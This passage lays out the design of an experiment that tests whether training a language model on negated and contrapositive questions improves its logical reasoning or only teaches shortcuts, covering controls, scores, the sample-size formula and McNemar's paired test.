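The team also adds controls. It gives a second copy of the model the same amount of training, but only on base and passive questions, to show how much of any gain comes from learning the task and its answer format. It asks each base question five times, unchanged, to measure random variation, and also gives the models the same problems in symbols. It trains each version from at least three random starting points because a single run can do well by chance.

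**Choose the scores.** The main score is the share of families in which the model gets the base question, the double negation and the contrapositive all right. The team chooses this before seeing any results. It also reports the following:

- accuracy on each form
- consistency on the three trained forms
- the share of families with every answer wrong
- the shares of "Cannot be determined" and unreadable answers

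For pairs, it can add the relative consistency from *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, alongside plain consistency.

**Calculate the sample size.** The same families go to the model before and after training, so only those whose result changes are informative. Let d be the share of families that change in either direction and g the net gain. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number of independent families needed is:

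n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

If the team expects 16% of families to go from fail to pass and 8% to go from pass to fail, then d = 0.24, g = 0.08, and n is 292. Families from the same template tend to change together, so the team needs more than 292. With six families per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their changes, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, to 438, so the planned 450 are enough. To detect a gain of 5 points with the same d and correlation, the team would need about 1,130 families.

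**Run the paired test.** McNemar's test compares the families that the model gained with those it lost:

z = (gained − lost) ÷ √(gained + lost)

Dividing z by √1.5 roughly corrects for the shared templates. Resampling whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did, is more accurate. A gain is significant if the corrected z is above 1.96. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Consistency before and after | Gained | Lost | Corrected z |
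|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forms, both outcomes | 50% → 80% | 150 | 15 | 8.6 |
| Withheld forms, outcome A | 40% → 41% | 57 | 52 | 0.4 |
| Withheld forms, outcome B | 40% → 48% | 72 | 36 | 2.8 |

Outcome A would count as shortcut learning if the new errors also follow a pattern, such as flipped answers to double negations. Without such a pattern, the team could say only that the gain is limited to the trained forms. Another sign of a shortcut would be the model answering "Yes" or "No" more often after training when the fact about rain is missing.

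Outcome B would count as evidence of better reasoning if three further conditions hold. First, the trained model must beat the control model on the withheld forms in the same paired test. If the control model gains as much, the improvement comes from ordinary practice with the task, not from the negated questions. Second, the trained model must do at least as well as before when the fact is missing. Third, it must also improve on the problems in symbols, because a gain only in words would suggest that it had learned to read the questions better.
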